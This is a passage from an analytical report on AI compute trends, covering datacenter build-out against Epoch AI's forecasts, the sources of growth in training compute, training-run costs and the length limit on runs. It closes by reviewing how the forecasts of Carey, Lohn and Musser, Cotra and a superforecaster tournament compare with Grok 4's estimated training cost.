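| New Carlisle | January 2026 | About 1.1 GW in March 2026 |
| Colossus 2 | February 2026 | About 1.3 GW in June 2026 |
| Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta | March 2026, borderline | 0.8 to 0.9 GW in November 2026 |
| Meta Prometheus | May 2026 | 0.8 to 0.95 GW in November 2026 |
| OpenAI Stargate Abilene | July 2026 | About 1.2 GW in November 2026 |

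None of the five sites met its date. Three crossed the mark two to four months late, and two probably still hadn't by late November. Epoch AI's power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value only about 80% of the time, so New Carlisle's two-month delay could easily be measurement error. The delay at Prometheus is better documented. In August, infrared drone video showed heat above only four of the six tent-like buildings next to one of its power plants.

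Abilene's final step is less certain. Oracle, which owns the chips there, said on 10 September that it had delivered six of the eight buildings. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate where the US sites stand* had earlier projected completion by the end of that month. Epoch AI now assumes the last two buildings opened around 1 November, based on how long the others took. The latest figure for Prometheus is also identical to an earlier projection for 30 November, so it may not reflect a new observation.

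Other plans had mixed results. Colossus 2 met two of Epoch AI's forecasts, reaching 1.1 million H100-equivalents by July 2026 and 1.4 million by the end of the year. New Carlisle's next expansion slipped from June to about October. A site in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, was due to reach 990,000 H100-equivalents in mid-November, but later that month it wasn't among the five largest sites, the smallest of which had 769,000. The first phase of Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin seems to have opened in April, a month late, and Epoch AI now expects the whole site to be complete in 2028 instead of September 2027.

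Companies' own announcements need more caution. According to Infobae's *El nuevo centro de datos de Elon Musk consume más energía* (2026), Musk said in January 2026 that Colossus 2 was operating at 1 GW and would reach 1.5 GW by April. Epoch AI estimates that it had 239 MW of IT power in January and 490 MW in April. Including cooling would raise April's figure to about 0.7 GW (own arithmetic), less than half the 1.5 GW Musk had predicted.

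Companies may also install chips before they have the electricity to run them. Skidmore (2026) reports in *Tennessee Valley Authority Connects SpaceX’s 1.2GW Colossus 2 Data Center* that it is unclear how much of SpaceX's claimed capacity around Memphis is operating. The site's connection to the public grid in late 2026 should help, but the utility did not confirm how much power was immediately available.

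### How much of a site works on one run

A site's capacity limits the size of a training run there, and most runs probably use much less. Epoch AI counts buildings up to about 10 km apart as one site, whether or not a network connects them. Even at a fully connected site, the owner can divide the chips between several training runs and customers. For example, Anthropic, the coding company Cursor and SpaceX's own AI developers all use Colossus 2.

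Colossus 1 was more clearly a single training cluster. In 2025, SemiAnalysis described it as the largest fully operational cluster that could work as one system, excluding Google's linked datacenters. If xAI had used all 200,000 H100s and H200s to train Grok 4 in 16-bit arithmetic, the run would have taken about 73 days at 40% utilization. Spreading the same work over nine months would still have required about 54,000 chips (own arithmetic). FP8 training could have reduced that number, but the run almost certainly used more GPUs than Meta's 16,384.

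Epoch AI projected in late 2025 that the largest training run two years later could use about 2.5 million H100-equivalents. Colossus 2 should have about 1.8 million early in 2027, and Epoch expects no site to have much more capacity than Colossus 2 until the second half of that year. A run using 2.5 million would therefore have to wait for a larger site or use more than one.

### Training across several sites

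Developers can spread a training run over distant sites because data parallelism requires exchanging gradients only once per step. If Meta had split its copies of Llama 3.1 405B evenly between two cities, each site could have averaged its own gradients and then sent the result to the other, about 810 GB per step at two bytes per gradient. Sending that in 6.3 seconds, while the next step's calculations ran, would have required a connection of about one terabit per second in each direction (own arithmetic).

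Distance would matter little for this exchange, because a signal takes about 5 milliseconds to travel 1,000 km through optical fibre. Using tensor parallelism to split each layer between the cities would be much slower, because each GPU would make about 500 exchanges per step. This would add at least 2.5 seconds to each step (own arithmetic), even with unlimited bandwidth.

Sites can reduce the traffic by training separately for many steps between exchanges. Exchanging once every 100 steps would cut the required bandwidth to about 10 gigabits per second, but the sites' copies of the model would diverge, which can make training less effective.

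Pilz and colleagues expect power shortages to push companies towards splitting training runs across sites, which would let them draw on several power grids. They project that the leading AI supercomputer of 2030 would need 9 GW, more than any existing industrial facility. Google has gone furthest with this approach. *Data Centers 2026* ranks its groups of campuses around Omaha and Columbus as the two largest AI sites, and cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that about half of the Columbus group's 1 GW serves AI. According to Epoch AI, clusters that join several campuses were still uncommon in mid-2026, and developers had demonstrated them only on runs smaller than the largest.

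## How much of the growth came from better chips, more chips and longer runs?

The size of a site shows how much computing a developer could put into one run, but not how much the largest runs used. Epoch AI studied models that ranked among the ten largest by training compute when they were released, starting in 2018, and measured how fast three factors in training compute had grown: throughput per chip, the number of chips and training time. Each contributed at least a quarter of the growth, and the number of chips contributed most.

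### The three growth rates

The first two columns of figures are Epoch AI's, and the others are own arithmetic.

| Source of growth | Growth per year | 10th to 90th percentile | Growth in seven years | Doublings in seven years | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Throughput per chip | 1.41 times | 1.36 to 1.48 | 11 times | 3.5 | 27% |
| Number of chips | 1.69 times | 1.50 to 1.91 | 39 times | 5.3 | 41% |
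| Training time | 1.53 times | 1.37 to 1.71 | 20 times | 4.3 | 33% |

Epoch AI fitted a straight line to the logarithm of each term over time, and the slope gives the yearly growth rate. To test how much the result depended on the particular models in its list, it drew 500 new samples from the list, in which a model could appear several times or not at all, and refitted the lines to each sample. This method, called a bootstrap, gives the ranges in the table. It can't correct for models whose developers keep the details secret, because those are missing from every sample.

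The three rates multiply to 3.65 times a year, but training compute itself grew 4.17 times a year. Over seven years, the gap compounds to a factor of about 2.6 (own arithmetic). Epoch AI attributes it to missing data. A developer may disclose which chips it used but not how many, so each rate was estimated from a somewhat different set of models. When Epoch AI took only the models with all three figures, multiplied the figures for each model and fitted a trend to the results, it got 4.27 times a year, which is not statistically different from 4.17.

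### From growth rates to shares

The share of growth credited to better chips shouldn't depend on the length of the period if the yearly growth rates are the same. Comparing the seven-year factors directly makes it depend on that length. Those factors add up to 70, and better chips account for 11 of that, or 16%. The same calculation with the yearly increases of 41%, 69% and 53% gives better chips 25%.

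Counting doublings solves the problem, because factors multiply but doublings add. In seven years the three terms together doubled about 13 times, and better chips supplied 3.5 of those doublings, or 27%. Over one year or twenty, the share would be the same. Any logarithm works as well as a count of doublings:

**share of a term = ln(its yearly growth) ÷ sum of the same logarithm for all three terms**

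For throughput per chip, that is 0.344 ÷ (0.344 + 0.525 + 0.425), or 27%. (The shares in the table add up to 101% because of rounding.)

### How much the shares could change

Epoch AI repeated the analysis with the five largest models at each date and with the fifteen largest, and found no statistically significant differences. The biggest change was in the top five, where the number of chips accounted for 48% of the growth, compared with 40% in the top ten.

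The starting year matters more for throughput per chip, which grows 1.6 times a year instead of 1.4 if the analysis starts in 2017. Nvidia introduced tensor cores that year, so the earlier start probably captures more of the one-time jump in speed they brought. At 1.6 times a year, throughput per chip would rise 27-fold in seven years rather than 11-fold, and its share of the growth would increase to about a third if the other rates stayed the same (own arithmetic).

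The missing data leave a similar range for the share of growth that came from better chips. That share would be 24% if better chips produced none of the unexplained growth, and again about a third if they produced all of it (own arithmetic). On any of these assumptions, more chips and longer runs together contributed about twice as much as better chips, or more.

If utilization were included as a fourth term, it would account for only about 7% of the growth, with a 90% interval from 0% to 12%.

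Going back much further would include a period when compute grew faster. Epoch AI suggests, without much confidence, that developers could scale up quickly then because they were starting from small GPU clusters. Beyond about 10²² FLOP, they needed large dedicated clusters and better hardware, and growth slowed. A run of that size would have taken about 550 Nvidia P100s a month at 33% utilization (own arithmetic). If Epoch AI is right, the trend Carey extrapolated came partly from a stage of growth that was ending as he wrote.

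### Why whole clusters show an even split

In Pilz and colleagues' study of AI supercomputers, better chips account for half the growth, because the number of chips and the speed of each both grew about 1.6-fold a year. A cluster has no training time, so longer runs don't contribute to its growth. If longer runs are also excluded from Epoch AI's figures, better chips account for 40% of the growth and more chips for 60%, and their combined growth is 2.4-fold a year, close to the 2.5-fold that Pilz and colleagues found for whole clusters (own arithmetic).

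The two studies nearly agree on the number of chips, so the remaining disagreement is about chip speed. Timing may explain part of it, because new clusters get the latest chips well before anyone releases a model trained on them. The cluster data run to early 2025, when the largest system already consisted of H100s and H200s. The samples also differ, because many of the clusters were scientific machines.

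### A faster chip is not always cheaper computing

These shares don't separate hardware progress from spending. A chip with twice the throughput at twice the price counts as a better chip, though it makes computing no cheaper. If chip prices fall, a developer can buy more chips with the same budget, and the gain appears under "more chips".

The GB300 has about 118 times the 16-bit throughput of the P100 but only about 21 times as much per dollar. Cottier and colleagues found that AI chips made up only 44% of the average cost of hardware and energy for a training run, with the rest of the server accounting for 29%, the network between servers 17% and energy 9%. Halving the price of the chips alone would therefore have cut that cost by only 22% (own arithmetic).

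### What the training runs cost

Cottier and colleagues estimated the cost of 41 models, each among the ten largest when released, using 142 purchase and rental prices from 2015 to 2023. In their main method, the cost of a run is the value its hardware loses during training, plus electricity. They assume hardware loses about 28% of its value in a year as better chips arrive.

Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained on 16,384 H100 GPUs, illustrates the method. If an H100 cost $30,000, Cottier and colleagues' allowances for servers and networking bring the price to about $60,500 per GPU, or $990 million in total. If the hardware was a year old when training began, it would have been worth about 72% of that. It would then have lost 7% of its remaining value over the 78 days of training, so the run cost about $50 million before electricity (own arithmetic). Cottier and colleagues found a similar gap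 between purchase price and run cost for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. Its hardware cost $800 million to buy, but the run cost $40 million.

Estimates of training costs differ widely by method, but they grow at similar rates. Charging each run for the value its hardware loses gives growth of 2.4 times a year since 2016. Using cloud rental prices gives costs about twice as high on average, growing 2.5 times a year, and the cost of buying the hardware also grew 2.5 times a year. Leaving out Google's TPUs makes the most difference, raising growth to about 3 times a year. Google doesn't sell TPUs, so Cottier and colleagues had to estimate their cost.

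Growth in compute per dollar is the growth in compute divided by the growth in cost. If costs rose by a factor of 2.4 a year, compute per dollar grew by a factor of about 1.7 a year, and higher spending accounted for 61% of the growth in compute. If costs tripled each year, compute per dollar grew by a factor of 1.4 a year, and spending accounted for 77% (own arithmetic). The second estimate fits the measured price-performance of chips better. Both are rough because the cost and compute figures cover different years, but they are consistent with Epoch AI's judgement that most of the growth in training compute since 2010 came from increased spending.

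Cottier and colleagues projected that the most expensive publicly announced model would cost about $1 billion to train by the start of 2027. They noted that costs might reach that level sooner, since Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said in April 2024 that developers would spend close to $1 billion on a single training run that year.

### What the laboratories spend on computing

AI companies have disclosed much more about their total spending than about individual runs. According to Sacra, a firm that researches private companies, Anthropic's compute and infrastructure expense was $18.8 billion in the first nine months of 2026, 4.3 times as much as in the same months of 2025. Just over half of it came in the third quarter (own arithmetic). Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts annual growth in compute spending at a factor of 4 for Anthropic and 3 for OpenAI.

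Some of this money went to higher prices. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that Anthropic blamed its operating loss mainly on computing bought under short-term commitments, which cost significantly more than its multi-year deals. Sacra puts this short-term computing at $5 billion. If all of it fell in the third quarter, it was about half of that quarter's bill (own arithmetic).

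Both companies plan to spend far more. Anthropic has committed to spend about $895 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure, according to Nolan. OpenAI gave investors a compute target of $600 billion in February 2026 and put the figure at $856 billion in a July presentation, as Stan (2026) reports in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*. These are commitments and targets, so they can't be added to past spending.

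A laboratory's total computing bill also doesn't show what one training run costs. Cottier and colleagues estimate that developing a model takes 1.2 to 4 times as much computing as its final training run, not counting the computing used to serve customers. Anthropic's bill could therefore grow fourfold in a year while the cost of its largest run grew much more slowly.

### Why runs cannot keep getting longer

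A longer run has to start earlier, with older chips and training methods. In *The longest training run* (2022), Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues worked out when this stops being worthwhile. Suppose chips and methods together improve at a continuous rate g. A run of length L that ends on a fixed date then gets useful compute per dollar in proportion to L × e^(−gL). The first factor rewards a longer run, and the second penalises the earlier start. The product is highest when

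**L = 1/g**

so faster progress makes the best run shorter. With the rate of hardware progress they used in 2022, and no progress in methods, the limit was 3.6 years. Adding better methods reduced it to 1.2 years.

Epoch AI later updated the rates and now assumes that price-performance improves by a factor of 1.35 a year and that better methods cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of 3 a year. With these rates, g is ln 1.35 + ln 3, or about 1.4, and the limit is 8.6 months, with an interval from 6.1 to 14.2 months. Training time for the largest language models has grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020. At that rate, it would reach the limit in May 2027.

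By the same formula, a one-year run gets only 6% less useful compute per dollar than an 8.6-month run with the same end date, but a two-year run gets 54% less (own arithmetic). A developer could reasonably exceed the limit by a few months, but it couldn't reasonably keep lengthening its runs by half every year.

Growing budgets could lower the limit on run length. Epoch AI left them out because developers can add new chips during a run, so they needn't delay the start until they have more money. But a 2026 addition to *The longest training run* shows that budgets still matter if a developer has to choose its training method at the start, because waiting would let it use a better method on all the chips it adds later. Putting Epoch AI's newer rates into the added formula, with budgets growing 2.4 times a year, gives a limit of about 7 months, which the trend would have reached in the autumn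 of 2026 (own arithmetic).

Once training runs stop getting longer, better chips and more chips would together increase training compute only 2.4-fold a year. To make up the difference, developers would have to increase the number of chips 2.6-fold a year instead of 1.69-fold (own arithmetic). Epoch AI suggests they could build clusters faster or spread training across more clusters.

Developers would also need a larger share of the world's chips. The total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI. If each chip improves 1.41-fold a year, the number of chips grows only about 1.8-fold. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used only 20–30% of global AI compute in 2025, so they could still take a larger share. If they made up the whole difference this way, and their largest runs kept using the same fraction of their computing power,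 they would need all of the world's AI compute within three to four years (own arithmetic).

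## Did the forecasters misjudge hardware or spending?

When measured values replace the forecasters' assumptions one at a time, the growth trend they extrapolated turns out to matter far more than what they assumed about chips or money. Higher spending did supply most of the growth in training compute, but the forecasts had allowed for large budgets. Carey allowed a company $20 billion for a single run. The $13.25 billion that Lohn and Musser thought improbable is about 27 times Epoch AI's estimate of Grok 4's training cost, one of the highest on record.

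### Changing one input at a time

Lohn and Musser thought $4.6 million was the likeliest cost of training GPT-3 in 2020. The $13.25 billion they took from the search for the Higgs boson is about 2,900 times as much. If compute grew 11.5-fold a year and prices stayed flat, the cost of the largest run would cover that distance in (own arithmetic):

T = ln(2,880) / ln 11.5 = 7.97 / 2.44 ≈ 3.3 years

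That is September 2023. Lohn and Musser arrived at May 2023 because they started from the trend line, which put the cost of a mid-2020 run at $9.4 million.

The table repeats the calculation with compute per dollar improving 37% a year and compute growing 4.2-fold a year. The first figure is within the measured range of 30% to 49%, and the second is Epoch AI's estimate for the period after 2018. The last column raises the ceiling tenfold. All the results are this report's own calculations.

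| Growth in training compute | Growth in compute per dollar | Years to $13.25 billion | Years to $132.5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11.5-fold a year | None | 3.3 | 4.2 |
| 11.5-fold a year | 37% a year | 3.7 | 4.8 |
| 4.2-fold a year | None | 5.6 | 7.2 |
| 4.2-fold a year | 37% a year | 7.1 | 9.2 |

Better hardware delays reaching the ceiling by six months on the fast trend and by 19 months on the slow one. Raising the ceiling tenfold similarly adds 11 months in the first row and about two years in the last.

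Correcting both the trend and the hardware rate adds 3.8 years to the first result. Correcting the hardware rate accounts for 0.5 years of that if it is done first and 1.6 years if it is done after correcting the trend. On average across the two orders, the trend accounts for about three-quarters of the delay and hardware for about a quarter (own arithmetic).

Starting from GPT-3's cost, and with GDP growing 3% a year from about $22 trillion, the old compute trend with flat prices would make one training run cost as much as the entire US GDP in October 2026. Correcting only the hardware rate delays that date to September 2027, and correcting only the trend delays it to spring 2031. Correcting both delays it to mid-2034 (own arithmetic).

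### What happened between GPT-3 and Grok 4

These reruns are hypothetical, but Grok 4 allows a check against an actual training run. The short news item *Grok 4 was one of the most expensive AI models to train* reports Epoch AI's estimate that the training cost around $490 million. Renting H100s for the same work at $1.70 an hour, with 40% utilization, would have cost about $600 million (own arithmetic), so the estimate looks reasonable.

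Training Grok 4 took about 1,600 times as much compute as GPT-3 and cost about 107 times as much ($490 million, up from $4.6 million), so each dollar bought about 15 times as much compute. Over the five years between the two models, compute grew 4.2-fold a year, cost 2.5-fold and compute per dollar 1.7-fold. The increase in spending alone would have raised compute about 107-fold, compared with about 15-fold from the improvement in compute per dollar alone (all own arithmetic).

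By this count, spending accounts for 63% of the growth in compute. The true share is probably a little higher. The GPT-3 cost estimate is based on rental prices, while the Grok 4 estimate seems to include only the value the hardware lost during the run. Estimates based on rental prices are usually about twice as high, so GPT-3 might have cost $2.3 million on the same basis as Grok 4. Spending would then account for 73% of the growth, and compute per dollar would have improved by 48% a year (own arithmetic).

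Most of the forecast error, by contrast, came from the compute trend. On Lohn and Musser's trend line, a run in July 2025 would have needed about 5.4 billion petaFLOP/s-days. At their 2021 price of $450 each, it would have cost $2.4 trillion, about 5,000 times the estimate for Grok 4. That run would have used 930 times as much compute as Grok 4, and cheaper computing explains the remaining factor of 5.3. Counted in doublings, the trend accounts for 80% of the error and hardware for 20% (own arithmetic), close to the split from the reruns.

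### Has any run passed the ceilings?

If the forecasters had underestimated budgets, some developer should by now have spent more on a single training run than they thought possible. The table compares the estimated $490 million cost of training Grok 4 with the forecasters' figures and with a forecast by Ajeya Cotra. The percentages were calculated for this report.

| Sum for one run | Who named it | Grok 4's cost as a share |
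|---|---|---|
| $450 million | Lohn and Musser, who called it "not unobtainable" | 109% |
| $1 billion | Cotra, as a forecast for 2025 | 49% |
| $13.25 billion | Lohn and Musser, who thought it improbable in the near term | 3.7% |
| $20 billion | Carey, as the limit for a private company | 2.5% |
| $200 billion | Carey, as the limit for the US government | 0.2% |

Only the lowest sum falls below the estimate, and the margin is smaller than the likely error. Later models don't change this comparison much. In *The price of the frontier*, Poleg tracks the record cost of a training run in Epoch AI's database up to July 2026 and finds that it was still in the hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times the cost of GPT-4.

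Developers rarely publish costs, so the database could be missing a more expensive run, but company budgets limit how expensive it could be. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, but only about $500 million of that went to the final training runs of the models it released. Together, those runs cost about as much as Lohn and Musser's lowest sum. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic's compute spending had reached almost $40 billion a year by the third quarter of 2026. A $13.25 billion run would have taken about a third of that (own arithmetic), and the same budget also has to pay for serving customers.

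Carey's limit was generous in this respect, because it roughly equalled a large company's annual research budget. If developers spend a tenth of their research computing on final runs, as OpenAI did, a $20 billion run would imply a research computing budget of $200 billion.

But companies have certainly spent these sums on sites full of chips. At about $60,500 for each H100 with its share of servers and networking, the 200,000 chips at xAI's Colossus 1 would have cost $12 billion. The 440,000 chips at Colossus 2 in June 2026 would have cost $18 billion to $31 billion, depending on whether the price covers only the GPU module or a complete rack (own arithmetic). A site can train many models during its life, though, so each run uses up only part of its value.

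Confusing the cost of buying hardware with the cost of a single training run can make a ceiling seem much closer than it is. Fortune (2024) published an Epoch AI projection that the hardware for training the most expensive models would cost $140 billion by 2030. Jaime Sevilla of Epoch AI called it "a naive extrapolation". The figure is for buying the hardware, so it doesn't imply that a single run would cost anywhere near that much.

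Colossus 2, the largest existing site, could in principle take a run past $13.25 billion if the chips are counted at rental prices. It had about 580,000 chips in late November 2026, judging by its H100-equivalents. If SpaceX used all of them for one nine-month run, the hardware would lose about $5 billion to $9 billion of its value. Renting that many B200s for nine months at September's price of $6.75 an hour would cost about $26 billion (own arithmetic). The rental figure is the fairer test of Lohn and Musser's claim because they worked with rental prices. There is no sign of such a run, though, and SpaceX shares the site with other companies.

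If the cost of a training run kept growing 2.5-fold a year, as it did between GPT-3 and Grok 4, it would reach $13.25 billion in early 2029 and $20 billion later that year (own arithmetic). So when Lohn and Musser doubted in 2022 that anyone would soon spend as much on a model as on finding the Higgs boson, they were right for at least four years.

### A forecast without a stall

Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, published a 2020 forecast in which AI compute did not stall. She wanted to know when developers could afford to train an AI system powerful enough to transform the economy. As Epoch AI explains, this required separate forecasts for the price of computing and for developers' willingness to spend, both of which can now be compared with what happened.

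Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* quotes Cotra's report at length. Cotra thought it quite likely that someone would complete a $20 million training run by the end of 2020 and an $80 million run by the end of 2021. She forecast a $1 billion run by 2025, which required spending to double about every six months. She thought that pace was consistent with recent growth and with the resources of companies like Google. After 2025, she expected spending to double about every two years, reaching $100 billion in 2040, and eventually to level off at about 1% of the largest country's GDP.

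Cotra's early spending figures look too high. GPT-3 cost about a quarter of her 2020 figure, and GPT-4, in 2023, cost only half of her 2021 figure. But her figures included runs that developers kept secret, which she guessed were two to eight times as large as published ones, so public data can't confirm that she was too high. For 2025, she forecast $1 billion, about twice the estimated cost of Grok 4. She became less confident in that forecast in 2022, after technology shares fell.

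On hardware, Cotra assumed that the price of computing would halve every 2.5 years, so a dollar would buy 32% more computing each year. She knew that the trend over the previous decade was slower, but she didn't want to extrapolate it too far because an older, faster trend had lasted much longer. She also expected chips designed for deep learning to bring a one-time gain of about sixfold within five to ten years, with a factor of 3 from moving data more cheaply and a factor of 2 from 8-bit arithmetic.

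That rate has held up well, at the low end of the 30% to 49% that later studies measured. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines* had called the hardware forecast too optimistic. The factor of 2 from 8-bit numbers was too optimistic for training, where tests have found speed-ups of around 1.3 times, but faster chips made up for it.

Cotra did less well on how much computing a dollar already bought. In 2022 she corrected three of her assumptions:

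- She had used Nvidia's V100 as her reference chip, but the A100 did two to three times as much per dollar.
- Large companies paid a half to a third of the rental price she had used.
- Utilization had risen from about a third to perhaps a half.

Together these corrections multiply compute per dollar by 6 to 13.5 (own arithmetic). Her revised figure for 2025 was 3.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar, so her original figure must have been about 3 to 6 × 10¹⁷. Grok 4's compute divided by its estimated cost is 1.0 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar. By that measure, her original figure was too low by a factor of about 2 or 3, and her revised figure was too high by a factor of almost 4. Hadshar thought the revised figure was already too low, based on a comparison with an Epoch AI estimate from 2023. That estimate may cover only the best chips, whereas the cost of a training run also includes servers, networks and idle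 time.

Hadshar mainly compared Cotra with the participants in a 2022 forecasting tournament, who included superforecasters, people with unusually good records at predicting events. Their median forecast was that the most expensive training run by the end of 2024 would cost $35 million, and that this figure would then take more than eight years to double. Training GPT-4 had probably cost more than $35 million before the tournament closed.

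The table compares the three sets of assumptions with Grok 4. Lohn and Musser's row shows what staying on the old trend would have cost, an amount they never expected anyone to pay. All the figures in that row, the compute figures in the other rows, and Grok 4's FLOP per dollar are our own calculations.

| | Date | Cost of the largest run | FLOP per dollar | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
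| Lohn and Musser, old trend and flat prices | July 2025 | $2.4 trillion | 1.9 × 10¹⁷ | 4.7 × 10²⁹ |
| Cotra, original assumptions | 2025 | $1 billion | 3 to 6 × 10¹⁷ | 3 to 6 × 10²⁶ |
| Superforecasters | End of 2024 | $35 million | 7 × 10¹⁷ | 2.5 × 10²⁵ |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | $490 million | 1.0 × 10¹⁸ | 5 × 10²⁶ |

Cotra's assumptions give almost exactly the right amount of compute, partly by luck, because she overestimated spending and underestimated what a dollar would buy. Combining her revised hardware figure with the same $1 billion would have given nearly eight times Grok 4's compute.

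Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a blog post from February 2026, also finds that Cotra came close on the growth of both spending and compute per dollar, but didn't account for training runs getting longer. Her largest error was expecting training methods to improve by about 30% a year, when later estimates were nearer 200%. That explains much of why her date for transformative AI now looks late, but it doesn't affect the comparison of dollars and operations here.

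### Weighing the three explanations

The forecasters made mistakes about chips. Lohn and Musser judged the A100 by its FP32 performance and thought that shorter number formats would bring little further improvement. Together, these errors overstate the cost of compute by a factor of about 5 by 2025. Correcting them would have delayed the ceiling by eight months on the trend they used (own arithmetic).

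The forecasters' warning about traffic between processors is harder to judge, because they never said how many chips a run could use. Taken literally, it could have been their largest hardware error. Their example, the Megatron-Turing model, ran on 2,240 GPUs, based on the number of parallel copies. Meta used seven times as many for Llama 3.1 405B, and Grok 4 probably needed at least 24 times as many (own arithmetic). If networks had limited runs to about 2,240 GPUs, spending more on chips would not have made larger runs possible.

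Budgets rose where some forecasters expected reluctance to spend, especially after ChatGPT's success drew in investors. But this counts mainly against the superforecasters and Lohn's 2023 suggestion that companies were becoming less willing to pay. Nearly all of the superforecasters' error was in spending. Their figure for FLOP per dollar was within a factor of 1.5 of Grok 4's, but their cost figure was 14 times too low. At the rate costs were growing, the half-year between the two dates accounts for only about a factor of 1.6 of that gap (own arithmetic).

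Some of their reasoning came from the stall forecasts. One team cited Carey's article and calculated that a run on the old trend would have cost $0.2 billion to $1.5 billion in 2021. GPT-3 had cost only $4.6 million, so the team concluded that costs had flattened. The team was right that the old trend had ended, but costs still grew 2.5-fold a year. Other teams pointed to cost-cutting at Meta and Google, or to a shortage of text for training larger models.

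In early 2023, Epoch AI made a much better forecast of spending. Its projection started from a cost of $380 million for the most expensive training run of 2025, with a 90% interval from $55 million to $1.5 billion.

Carey, and later Lohn and Musser, correctly forecast that compute would stop doubling every 3.4 or 3.5 months, though the slowdown had already happened when Lohn and Musser made their forecast. Epoch AI dates it to around 2018, but the data are also consistent with any time from late 2016 to the summer of 2019.

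OpenAI's trend also ended on an unusual model, AlphaGo Zero, which used most of its compute to simulate games that became its training data. Epoch AI found that this model and its predecessor, AlphaGo Master, were enough to distort the trend among the largest models, making growth look faster before their release and slower after it. Epoch left both models out of its preferred estimate.

Using only models released before June 2020, Epoch AI estimates that training compute for the largest models grew 6.9-fold a year, with an interval from 5.9 to 8.0. At that rate, the cost of a training run would have risen from $4.6 million to $13.25 billion in 4.1 years if compute prices stayed flat, or in 4.9 years if hardware improved 37% a year (own arithmetic). A careful forecaster in 2020 would probably still have predicted a stall several years too early. Carey didn't have this data in 2018, because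 Epoch AI assembled it later. Lohn and Musser had less excuse, because they noted themselves that GPT-3 fell below the trend line.

The slower trend fits the period after GPT-3 well. If training compute had grown 4-fold a year from GPT-3, it would have reached about 3.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP in July 2025; at 5-fold a year, it would have reached 1.1 × 10²⁷ (own arithmetic). Grok 4's training compute falls between the two.

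### Spending also paid for better hardware

Hardware and spending aren't separate causes, although the comparison so far treats them that way. Buyers of AI chips paid for the new designs, packaging plants and high-bandwidth memory that made later chips faster. Epoch AI reports that Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026. The number of chips shipped rose about 65% from the previous quarter, but their total computing power doubled because Google was moving to more powerful chips. Few companies would design a new chip without the prospect of orders on that scale.

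Even the methods for using many chips at once were partly a response to demand. Lohn and Musser attributed them largely to fears that Moore's law was ending. They also warned readers not to discount new techniques "when financial incentives are so large", but they left that possibility out of their price calculations.

If compute per dollar had kept improving without AI at 32% a year, the FP32 rate for GPUs from 2006 to 2021, it would have grown by a factor of about 4 between GPT-3 and Grok 4. Crediting any improvement beyond that to AI spending raises spending's share of the growth in compute from 63–73% to about 81%. With the slower FP32 rate that Carey used, 21% a year, the share would be 87% (own arithmetic). Both shares are probably upper estimates, because some of the extra improvement came from changing the number format and from better utilization.

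The timing also suggests caution about crediting hardware gains to higher spending. Nvidia introduced tensor cores in 2017 and the H100 in 2022, before the largest increases in spending. When budgets surged in 2023 and early 2024, performance per dollar grew only about 6% a year, and the larger gain came with the next generation of chips. Demand also pushed prices up, first through Nvidia's higher margins and then through the memory shortage of 2026.

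Growth in compute is growth in spending multiplied by growth in compute per dollar, so a developer with a fixed budget who gets a better chip trains a larger model. The reruns hold compute growth fixed when hardware improves, which assumes that developers save the money instead. If developers raise their budgets 2.5-fold a year whatever chips cost, the cost of a run goes from $4.6 million to $13.25 billion in 8.7 years (own arithmetic), and hardware progress doesn't change the date it reaches that level.

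All of this makes it hard to say how much of the 5.3-fold fall in the price of computing since 2021 is due to engineers and how much to their customers. This uncertainty has little effect on the factor of 930, which arises because Lohn and Musser extrapolated a trend that the largest training runs had already stopped following.
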